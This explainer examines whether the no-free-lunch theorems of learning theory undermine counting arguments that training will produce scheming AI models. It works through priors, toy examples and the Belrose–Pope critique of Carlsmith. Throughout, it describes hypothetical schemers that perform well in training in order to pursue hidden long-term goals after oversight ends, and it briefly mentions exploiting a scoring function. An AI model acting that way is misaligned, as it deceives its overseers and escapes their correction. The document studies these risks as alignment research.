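# No-free-lunch theorems and counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

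## The two arguments and the terms they share

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of results in machine learning theory. Roughly, they show that if every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is equally likely to be the true one, no learning method beats chance on cases it has not seen. Cullen Schaffer published an early version in 1994, and David Wolpert published another in 1996. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best item in a large set. Wolpert returned to the subject in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

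Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems are newer and much less formal than the no-free-lunch theorems. In a counting argument, one infers that X is more likely than Y because there are more possible Xs than Ys. Here the Xs are AI systems that behave well in training only as a means to something else, and the conclusion is that training will probably produce one. Critics reply that this inference makes the same equal-likelihood assumption as the theorems, an assumption that fails for the problems on which real learners succeed. Whether this reply works depends on how closely the two cases match.

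### Learning from examples

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and each input has an output, called its label, which is also a whole number from 0 to 18. A fixed rule, called the target function, assigns the labels, and a learner tries to find this rule. Its training data consist of three labelled examples: 4 has the label 4, 8 has the label 8, and 11 has the label 11. The learner must then predict the labels of the sixteen unseen inputs, such as 0.

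Almost everyone would guess 0, assuming that the output equals the input. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with 19 wrapping round to 0, fits the three examples just as well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. For the input 0 it gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the training data. For each label from 0 to 18, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions give that label to the input 0.

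Turning this count into a prediction requires a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possibility before seeing any data. A uniform prior gives every possibility in a list the same probability. If the list contains all the functions from inputs to labels, the training data eliminate the functions that disagree with them and leave the rest equally probable, so every label for 0 still has a probability of 1/19. A learner that predicts "same as the input", one that predicts the cubic rule and one that picks blindly therefore all have an expected off-training-set error (the share of mistakes on inputs that were not in the training data) of 18/19. In the explainer *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, secret rolls of a die determine the unknown function, with one roll for each input. This makes the result nearly obvious, because the first eight rolls give no information about the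 ninth.

Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as an empirical fact that living things and machines still often learn well, and the explanation has to lie in what the uniform prior leaves out. Actual learners have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the training data. The preference for "output equals input" over the cubic is an example. It helps where the true rules tend to be of that kind and hurts elsewhere. Much of learning theory starts from an assumption of this sort. For example, *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) begins its account of learning from labelled examples by supposing that some function in a "simple enough to learn" class explains the data, at least approximately. That supposition is very improbable under a uniform prior over all functions, because such a prior puts the vast majority of its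 weight on functions that are nearly random, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter observe in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016).

The word "uniform" is ambiguous, though, because it doesn't specify which possibilities get equal probability. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row. Someone who began by giving every sequence of heads and tails the same probability must still say 50-50 for the next toss, because a thousand heads followed by tails was exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by heads. Someone else begins by giving equal probability to every possible bias of the coin, from always tails to always heads. By Laplace's rule of succession, that person's probability of heads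 after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 1001/1002 after the thousand heads. Both started from a uniform prior, but over different sets of possibilities, and only the second person can learn from the tosses. A claim that "all possibilities are equally likely" is therefore incomplete unless the possibilities are specified, whether they are goals or outcomes of coin tosses.

### The counting argument about goals

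Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The usual form, which uses random samples of the training data, is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A model that acts in an environment gets feedback as a score called reward. Developers score the model's behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was supposed to learn to collect a coin but instead learned to go to the end of the level. The two goals led to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour afterwards.

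A training-compatible goal is one whose pursuit would have produced good results throughout training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "max-reward goal" for nearly the same thing. If the only round gold objects in the training environments are coins, then "get gold coins" and "get round gold things" both qualify, and the rewards do not distinguish between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the model's inductive biases determine which goal it learns, just as they determine which function it learns when several fit the training data.

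A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to some other, longer-term goal. Carlsmith defines the term a little more narrowly, as a model that understands it is in training and aims for reward because it expects this to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. He borrows a toy case from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which trainers want a robot to go to location A but the robot's long-term goal is to be at B. The robot goes to A while the trainers can still modify it, and then goes to B. This strategy doesn't depend on the goal being B. A model that wanted as many paperclips as possible, over all time, would have the same reason to score well as a model that wanted staples.

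That observation drives the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith sets out in four steps:

1. Models that are not schemers "require fairly specific goals in order to get high reward".
2. Schemers can get high reward with "a very wide range" of goals, provided these reach beyond the episode, the stretch of time over which training puts pressure on the model's behaviour.
3. In this sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
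4. So, "other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer".

The gold coins illustrate the first step. If training rewards a model for the coins it collects in an episode, a non-schemer that scores well has to value one of only a few things: those coins, something that tracks them very closely, or the reward itself. The second step holds only if scheming serves the model's goals. On the best-known version, this requires that good performance protects those goals from further modification and that there is a decent chance of power being used to pursue them later. The argument assumes both conditions, though Carlsmith regards both as open questions.

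The quotation marks around "more" in the third step are Carlsmith's. The space of possible goals has no agreed boundaries and looks infinite, so he says that "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. (The possible weight settings of a network on a real computer are finite in number, so somebody could in principle count those.) Even with an agreed count, the fourth step needs one more ingredient, which a line of arithmetic brings out:

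odds of a schemer = (number of schemer goals ÷ number of non-schemer goals) × (average probability of one schemer goal ÷ average probability of one non-schemer goal)

Counting gives only the first ratio, the number of schemer goals to the number of other goals. If schemer goals outnumber the others by a thousand to one and every goal is equally likely, the odds of getting a schemer are a thousand to one. With the same count, the odds are even if training is a thousand times more likely to land on a typical non-schemer goal than on a typical schemer goal. The strict argument requires this second ratio, between the likelihoods of typical goals of each kind, to be close to 1.

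Carlsmith considers two ways of doing that. The first is to claim that SGD behaves as if it drew at random from the individual models that get high reward. The second is to argue that, because nobody knows which of these models SGD favours, we should treat them as equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. He is not satisfied with either, because training might well favour one whole class of models over another, and then the number of models in each class matters much less.

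Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, again assuming that scheming is a good strategy. So "absent some additional story about why training *won't* select a schemer", the possibility deserves substantial weight. This argument doesn't produce a ratio or require individual models to be equally probable. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the strict argument, that scheming is a serious possibility rather than the default expectation. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "not especially principled" but says that it moves him anyway. He gives an overall probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human, goal-directed model trained by the standard methods of 2023 would be scheming. He attributes this figure to his gut and did not calculate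 it from any count.

### Where the two cases match

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, compare Carlsmith's argument with a count of the functions a neural network could learn. Gyges's blog essay *Counting Arguments and AI* discusses the no-free-lunch theorems directly. Gyges argues that the theorems are correct but would matter in practice only if the problems people want to solve came at random from all possible problems. Arguments from the vast number of possible minds go wrong in the same way, according to Gyges, because they treat the size of a space as evidence about a search that does not sample it at random.

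| In learning | In the argument about goals | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Behaviour in training | Exact |
| Unseen inputs | New situations after training | Exact |
| Target function | The goal the model ends up with | In dispute |
| Uniform prior over functions | Equal weight for each training-compatible goal | In dispute |

The top two rows are exact because a trained model is a function from inputs to outputs. Its behaviour in training is the function's values on the training inputs, and a new situation is an input that was not among them. In both columns, a finite record eliminates some candidates but leaves every candidate that agrees with it.

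The third row's match between a target function and a model's goal is looser than it looks. A target function is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on the learner, while a model's goal is a product of training. The goal corresponds more closely to the function the learner produces. Ebtekar and colleagues cover this variant too. They imagine a statistician who picks a hypothesis at random from all the functions that fit the training data. This statistician also does no better than chance on unseen inputs, however orderly the true rule is. A uniform assumption about either the world or the learner is therefore enough to prevent generalisation, and Carlsmith's strict argument resembles the assumption about the learner. Researchers also dispute whether a model has a goal at all in the sense the argument needs, as something distinct from its pattern of behaviour, and Belrose and Pope doubt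 that it does.

In the last row, functions on a finite set of inputs form a definite list, but goals do not. People also disagree about whether those who worry about scheming are assuming equal weights. The left-hand entry is open to question too, because the theorem establishes what follows from a uniform prior but not whether anyone should hold one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports that Wolpert gives the uniform prior a preferred status, while the philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers that people who adopt such a prior are "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

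Writers disagree about what the failure of uniform reasoning about learning shows about uniform reasoning about goals. Belrose and Pope hold that it refutes the counting argument, because the same style of reasoning predicts that neural networks cannot generalise, and they do. Carlsmith and others who defend a modest use of counting hold that counting reflects how little we know about what training favours, and that success in learning does not by itself remove that ignorance. A third group holds that the mistake is to count functions, and that counting programs or network weights would predict successful learning and might still favour schemers. A fourth view, like MIRI's reply to Chollet, starts from the orderliness of the universe. It holds that this order rewards accurate beliefs but does not make any particular goal the correct one, so a learner's success with facts tells us little about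 what goals it will end up with.

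## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald work through a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A learner wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty based on whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or odourless. These three features give 2³ = 8 possible bowls and, since each bowl is either tasty or not, 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. The learner tastes six of the bowls and has to predict the other two.

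Suppose the four cold bowls were not tasty and the two hot, dull bowls were. Only the two hot, bright bowls remain. The six results rule out 252 of the 256 functions, which leaves four:

| Odourless bowl | Reeking bowl | A rule that gives these labels | Error if the learner predicts "both tasty" | Error if it predicts "only the odourless one" | Error if it predicts "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
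| Tasty | Tasty | Tasty if hot | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tasty | Not tasty | Tasty if hot, unless bright and reeking | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Not tasty | Tasty | Tasty if hot, unless bright and odourless | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Not tasty | Not tasty | Tasty if hot and dull | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every prediction, including the one missing from the table ("only the reeking one"), has an error of 0 on one function, 1/2 on two and 1 on one. Any learner, however sophisticated, must make one of these four predictions, so its expected error is 1/2 if the four functions are equally likely. If the six bowls had given different results, four other functions would remain, with the same pattern of errors.

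Feedback after each prediction doesn't help either. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, someone predicts each morning whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing whether it was tasty on the previous days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible strategies. Every strategy makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three histories, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one.

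### The theorem for prediction

Wolpert and Schaffer extended this result to any finite set of inputs. With two labels and a uniform prior over target functions, every learner has an expected off-training-set error of 1/2, whatever its training set, as long as that set leaves out some inputs. Schaffer called his version a "conservation law for generalization performance". Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved a version for any number of labels, K, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. As in the nineteen-label example, each label has probability 1/K at an unseen input, whatever the training data, so any prediction there is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The off-training-set error is an average over the unseen inputs, so for every learner its expected value is also 1 − 1/K, which is 1/2 for two labels.

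The theorem assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the labels are numbers and the penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, some learners are better than others even under the uniform prior, as Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper. If the labels 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, always guessing 1 gives an average penalty of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3. This advantage comes from guessing near the middle and doesn't depend on the data.

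The best-known illustration of the theorem concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods by hiding part of the training data, training each method on the rest, and keeping the one that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the worst predictor. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation has lower expected error than cross-validation on inputs outside the training set for as many target functions as it has higher error.

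In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert works out a case with two methods. One predicts that every unseen input has the label that was more common in the training data, and the other predicts the less common label. Suppose all six bowls in the training data were tasty. Cross-validation picks the first method and predicts that the last two bowls are tasty, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and predicts that neither is. If all eight bowls are tasty, cross-validation gets both predictions right and anti-cross-validation gets both wrong. If the last two are not tasty, the scores are reversed. A uniform prior gives these two possibilities the same probability, although most people would find the second one odd.

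Wolpert also proves a version that averages over all possible priors instead of assuming a uniform prior over functions. If learner A beats learner B under some set of priors, it must do correspondingly worse than B under the rest. He describes the averaging as a mathematical tool and rejects the reading on which he gives the uniform prior a preferred status. He also points out that knowing the real world is not uniform is not enough to choose a learner, because the choice depends on *how* the world departs from uniformity. Similarly, if training does not treat all training-compatible goals equally, the counting argument loses a premise, but it remains open whether training favours schemers or disfavours them.

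### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. Here an algorithm looks for the input with the best value, such as the cheapest design for a bridge. It checks one input at a time, sees its value, and uses everything seen so far to decide where to look next. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as follows, for any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m and any score k:

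Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a has seen after m steps on the function f, and c turns that list into a score, for instance the lowest value found. The symbol δ is 1 if the two things in its brackets are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which an algorithm scores exactly k, and by the theorem the two counts are always equal. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that moves towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that moves towards lower ones.

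The theorem compares algorithms by the number of different inputs they check and ignores running time. It also assumes that they never check an input twice, although many real algorithms repeat checks. Under these conventions, if n of the N inputs are optimal, every algorithm needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) checks on average to find one. With eight bowls and a single best one, that is 4.5 checks.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions ...*, connects the search theorem with learning. He proves that all search algorithms perform equally well exactly when, given any values seen so far, every unchecked input has the same probability of having any particular value. In one of his illustrations, someone takes a thousand samples from each of two groups of candidate solutions. The first group scores an average of 0.7 and the second 0.3, and the person has to bet on which group the next high score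 will come from. Under the conditions of the theorem, the samples don't help with the bet, and the difference between the groups was an extreme coincidence.

### The exact condition, and how rare it is

The search theorem doesn't require a uniform prior over *all* functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, for a set of equally likely functions, all search algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function in it, the set also contains every function made by shuffling which inputs get which values.

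Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with functions that give a 0 or a 1 to each of four inputs. The four functions with a single 1 form a closed set, because moving the 1 to a different input always produces another function in the set. On average, no search order finds the 1 faster than any other. Adding just one function with two 1s means the set is no longer closed, because the other functions with two 1s are missing.

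The condition applies to search, not to prediction. Suppose a learner sees the label of one input of a function drawn from the four with a single 1, and predicts the other three labels. Its expected error is 1/4 if it always predicts 0 and 3/4 if it always predicts 1. The learner can use the fact that 0s are more common than 1s because it chooses labels. A search algorithm chooses only which input to check next, and each unchecked input is equally likely to have the 1. The same difference appears in the earlier coin example, for the person who gave equal probability to every possible bias. That person considers all sequences with the same number of heads equally likely, so no order of inspecting the tosses should find a tail sooner than any other, but the tosses still give evidence about whether heads are common.

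In *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, Igel and Toussaint (2003) counted the sets of functions that are closed under permutation. The 256 oatmeal functions fall into nine groups, according to how many bowls they make tasty, from 0 to 8. Shuffling can turn a function into any other function in its group, but never into one outside it. A closed set must therefore contain all or none of each group, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets. That is a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁴ of all 2²⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets.

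This is itself a counting argument, and it has the usual weakness. It would show that real problems escape the theorem if classes of problems were drawn at random from all possible classes, but they aren't. Igel and Toussaint consider the possibility that the closed classes are the ones that matter in practice, and they give a better argument against it. In most real problems, some inputs are neighbours, and values don't jump from the lowest possible to the highest possible between neighbours. Shuffling the inputs can put the lowest and highest values side by side, so a class of problems with a limit on such jumps cannot be closed. A similar argument works for any class whose functions have fewer local minima (inputs with a lower value than all their neighbours) than they could have.

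Streeter reaches the same conclusion from the length of programs. If a search covers candidate solutions of 500 bytes each, with scores of 4 bytes, a table of every score would take 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, yet the scoring functions people use are programs of perhaps tens of megabytes. A short program can assign scores that could be shuffled among the inputs in an enormous number of ways. There are far too few short programs to produce every shuffle, so the set of functions with short programs is not closed under shuffling. In this example, the no-free-lunch result would fail even if the limit on program length were as high as 4 × 10¹²⁰⁵ bits. For functions of a real number, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) proves that no such theorem holds outside a few extreme cases.

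If the functions are not equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. Igel and Toussaint proved this, and Streeter proved a version that also covers infinite sets of functions. Breaking the condition guarantees only that some algorithm beats another by some measure of performance, which may not be a measure anyone cares about. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) examines when the theorem's average stops reflecting benchmark results.

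### Theorems that need no prior

People also use the name "no free lunch" for a result that involves no averaging. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) quotes it from a standard machine learning textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David: in tasks with two labels, "for every learner there exists a distribution on which it fails", while some other learner succeeds on it. The distribution determines which inputs turn up and what labels they have. The oatmeal table shows why the result holds. A learner that predicts "both tasty" fails completely if neither bowl is tasty, and a learner that predicts "neither" gets that case right.

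This worst-case theorem is much weaker than the averaged one. If a learner's average error over all functions is 1/2, its error must be at least 1/2 on some function, so the averaged theorem implies that every learner fails somewhere. The reverse does not follow, because the worst-case theorem requires only that each learner fail on a single task, which can be contrived. The learner could still do well on every problem anyone will ever meet. Critics of the counting argument about goals need the averaged theorem for their parallel, because the worst-case theorem contains no claim about what is likely.

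Belot's own theorems also avoid priors, but they go further and compare how many situations a learner fails in with how many it succeeds in. His learners watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next digit. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it is always right. Each finite string of digits has exactly one continuation that matches all the learner's later predictions, and the sequences it can learn are exactly these continuations. There are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, so the set of learnable sequences is countable. The set of all sequences is uncountable, so every learner fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it succeeds on.

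The result is much the same under a more lenient standard, which lets a learner keep making mistakes forever as long as they become vanishingly rare. A learner can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a meagre set, a standard topological notion of a negligibly small set. Belot also shows that no learner is best. Each has what he calls an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite digit and succeeds only where the original fails. And given any learner and any countable list of further sequences, there is another learner that learns everything the first one does plus the whole list. It switches between the first learner's method and a method for the list whenever it makes a mistake.

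That last construction also shows that the vast majority of possibilities can together have an arbitrarily low probability, so one needs a prior to claim that they are likely. The sequences that a computer program can generate form a countable set, so some learner succeeds on all of them (though no computer could run it). Under a prior that allows only such sequences, this learner is certain to succeed eventually. It still fails on uncountably many other sequences, which together have probability zero under this prior.

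### Unseen inputs and fresh samples

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to conflict with the rest of learning theory, which has many guarantees that particular methods work. This is partly because the two usually measure different errors. The no-free-lunch theorems concern off-training-set error, while most of learning theory uses the error on a fresh random sample from the same source as the training data. That sample can include inputs the learner has already seen.

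With eight bowls, the expected error over all bowls can be much lower than the off-training-set error. Suppose a learner memorises the six results, guesses at the other two, and is then tested on a bowl drawn at random from all eight. Three times in four the bowl is one of the six, and the learner gets it right. Otherwise it is wrong half the time under the uniform prior, so its expected error is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Its off-training-set error is still 1/2, and it has not generalised at all. Wolpert regards off-training-set error as a tool for separating memory from generalisation, not as the right or wrong measure. When there are so many possible inputs that a test input almost never repeats a training input, the two errors are nearly equal, and the difference between them can no longer explain the apparent conflict.

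A typical guarantee is that, for rules from a limited class and a large enough random sample, a rule's error on the sample will probably be close to its error overall. Wolpert showed that, without an assumption about the target function, it doesn't follow that a rule from a small class that fits a large sample well will probably do well on new inputs. If a learner ignores its data and always gives the same rule, and that rule happens to be right on all of 1,000 training inputs, its expected error on unseen inputs is still 1/2 under the uniform prior. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows for rare accidents, because the probability of such a good fit under that prior was only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In practice, rules from limited classes regularly fit large samples well, though each such fit would be extremely unlikely under a uniform prior.

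Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorems rule out a universal method that learns from data alone. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of rules that the user chooses, and that learning theory shows these methods do well *relative to* that class. In this sense cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, even though the two perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

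### Replacing the uniform prior

Under a simplicity prior, a function's probability falls as the length of its shortest description grows. In the oatmeal example, the number of features a function depends on can stand in for the length of its description. If, for illustration, each additional feature halves a function's weight, then a function that depends on one feature has half the weight of one that ignores all three, a function that depends on two has a quarter, and so on.

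The four functions that survived the six tastings now have different probabilities. "Tasty if hot" depends on one feature, "tasty if hot and dull" on two, and the two rules with an "unless" on all three. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, so their probabilities given the data are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The expected errors follow from the table:

- Predicting "both tasty", as the simplest rule does, gives 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 3/8.
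- Predicting "neither" gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 5/8.
- Predicting that only one of the two is tasty gives 1/2, whichever one it is.

So the learners are no longer equal, and the one that prefers the simplest fit does best. This takes only a mild bias toward simple functions. Of the 256 functions, 218 depend on all three features, and even after the halving they keep about 69% of the total weight. A preference for simple functions can still help when the prior puts most of its probability on complicated ones, because the result depends on the relative weights of the few functions that fit the data.

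Lattimore and Hutter do this in general. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and use a closely related prior named after Ray Solomonoff. An object's weight under this prior is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that produce it, so short programs dominate the total. They first prove that, with two labels and a fixed number of unseen inputs, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 once the set of inputs is large enough. The proof uses a learner that predicts 1 for every unseen input if all the labels so far were 1. The function that is 1 everywhere has such a short program that its probability stays above a fixed minimum however many inputs there are, while the probability of any function that is 1 on all the training data and 0 somewhere else becomes negligible. Lattimore and Hutter call this result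 "extremely weak" because it shows only that the error is below 1/2, not by how much.

Their second result is more useful, and it involves no prior over target functions. It concerns a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits the data. If the training set is a small, well-spread part of a large and easily described set of inputs, the learner's error on the unseen inputs is at most roughly

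2 × (complexity of the target function in bits) ÷ (number of training examples)

With a million training examples, the bound on the error is about 0.02 for a target function with a complexity of 10,000 bits. For a typical function on 100 million inputs, whose shortest description is about as long as the full table of its labels, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. Nearly all functions are of this second type, so the result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

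Both results have practical limits. No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so nobody can run the simplest-fit learner as defined, although ordinary compression programs give a rough substitute. The training data also have to be well spread. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which each of the sixteen strings of four binary digits is labelled with its first digit. If the training data contain only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0, and the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings are in the training data, the simplest fit will very likely be the true rule.

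## The view that successful learning refutes counting over goals

Neural networks routinely learn rules that hold on inputs that were not in their training data. In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope cited this success as evidence against the counting argument about schemers in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

### A parody about overfitting

A network overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data. Belrose and Pope take Carlsmith's strict counting argument and put overfitting in the place of scheming:

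1. To generalise beyond its training data, a network has to compute one of a fairly specific set of functions.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs.
3. In this sense, "more" networks overfit than generalise.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

The conclusion is false, so either a premise is false or the last step doesn't follow. The premises are hard to fault. Belrose and Pope consider them stronger than the premises about schemers, with good reason, since functions are easier to count than goals. That leaves the last step, from "more" to "more likely". Belrose and Pope say it relies on the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether, partly because the probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided.

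Before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed something like the parody's conclusion, that a model with more adjustable parameters than data points would overfit. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which illustrates the danger with curve fitting. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass exactly through any ten points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting an eleventh.

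Belrose and Pope parody the hazy counting argument in the same way: there are "lots of ways" for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so overfitting deserves substantial weight. They regard this conclusion as refuted too. Carlsmith answers that the weight was reasonable before the evidence came in, so the dispute is about how to reason from ignorance.

### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in which a neural network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. Each of the two numbers has 10,000 possible values, from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible problems. The answers run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions from problems to answers is therefore

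19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

Writing down the full table of answers for just one of these functions would take about 179 megabytes. The training data consisted of 992 problems. They fix the answers to those problems and leave the other 99,999,008 open, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Only one of these functions is addition. If they are all equally likely, the trained network has a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering any given unseen problem correctly, and a chance of about 10^−43 of getting ten out of ten.

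Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on unseen problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but an upper bound can be calculated by hand. With N unseen problems, there are at most 2^N ways to choose which answers are right. Each choice in which at least half the answers are right has a probability of at most (1/19,999)^(N/2). The share is therefore at most (2/√19,999)^N, which is roughly 10^−185,000,000 for N = 99,999,008.

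Networks trained on this problem do generalise to the test problems. The count implied that this was almost impossible, so a single success is enough to rule out the uniform prior over functions.

Counting also leads to a wrong prediction about how a network's width affects generalisation. A wider network can compute a larger range of functions, most of which do badly on unseen inputs, so wider networks should generalise worse. Belrose and Pope report that they usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, provided that the initial weights and the learning rate are scaled to the width. An inability to overfit doesn't explain this, because researchers have deliberately made networks that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the training data.

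A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to an experiment in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, learned to multiply small numbers but could not extend this to larger ones. This doesn't make the count right, since it also predicts failure on new problems of the *same* size. But it shows that "networks generalise" is too crude to predict how a network will behave in a very different situation.

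### No competence without a bias

A model drawn at random from all the functions that fit its training data would produce noise on other inputs rather than pursue an unwanted goal. This consequence of the parody is awkward for anyone who expects highly capable AI.

The robot in the earlier example, which goes to location A during training and then heads for B, has to recognise that training is over and find its way to B in circumstances it has not met before. Both skills require generalisation. Under a uniform prior over behaviours, the functions that make the robot go to B are as negligible a share of the total as those that make it stay at A, and nearly all the rest make it twitch. Such a prior therefore gives no reason to expect either the intended goal or a competent schemer.

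So expecting AI to be capable is inconsistent with holding a uniform prior over its behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who defends a different kind of counting argument, says in the comments on the essay that if models tended to overfit, he would worry much less about deception, but the models would also be less capable.

The same point applies to the informal claim that developers won't get what they train for because there are many ways to perform well in training. A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asks why this claim wouldn't also rule out everything that deep learning already does successfully. Chat assistants, for example, follow instructions they have never seen, even in other languages when the instruction data were in English. The reviewer says that "there are many ways" therefore cannot be the whole reason for expecting failure, but adds that this doesn't make alignment easy.

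Alex Turner, who had discussed a draft with Belrose and Pope, made the same objection in March 2024. Turner argues that the two arguments share a mechanism as well as a form, since both rely on inferring what SGD will find from what most functions are like, and that the question of what an AI will do after training is itself a question about generalisation. Turner, who now jokes about being an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, had earlier written two papers about how most goals tend to favour seeking power.

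Turner argues against a narrower claim than Belrose and Pope do: that a schemer will emerge from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, followed by light tuning on human feedback. Turner explicitly excludes models that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. This is a large exception, because Carlsmith's 25% estimate is for goal-directed models trained on varied tasks with long time horizons.

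### Could the count apply to goals alone?

A defender of the strict argument can accept all this and keep the uniform prior for goals only. On this view, training produces a competent planner through a strongly biased process, but the planner's goal is close to a random draw. The best justification Belrose and Pope can find for treating goals differently comes from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI has a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves goals, then the content of the slot explains the behaviour, and on Huemer's rule one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours.

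Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a trained model has a goal slot into which any goal could be put. They think of the model as a collection of habits that different situations activate, and of its "goal" as a convenient summary of those habits. One of their reasons is that a planner that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and could not take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for a particular task generally works better than assembling one from reusable parts.

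They also argue that even if a system contains an explicit goal, we may learn little from it about what the system does. In their example, a hospital's planning software uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating, but it would not make the software blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

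Another example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument against the theory of natural selection, which he said cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. The dots around a frog are usually flies, so both aims produce the same behavior. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no fact about which of the two the frog "really" wants. They think evolution had the easier problem of producing frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that SGD faces the same problem.

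This reply works less well when the situations change. One commenter on the essay cites South Korea's fertility rate of 0.78 children per woman as evidence that humans no longer behave as natural selection "trained" them to. Someone in the thread answers that the modern world was never a relevant scenario for evolution. That is true, but people who worry about scheming have in mind scenarios that were not part of training.

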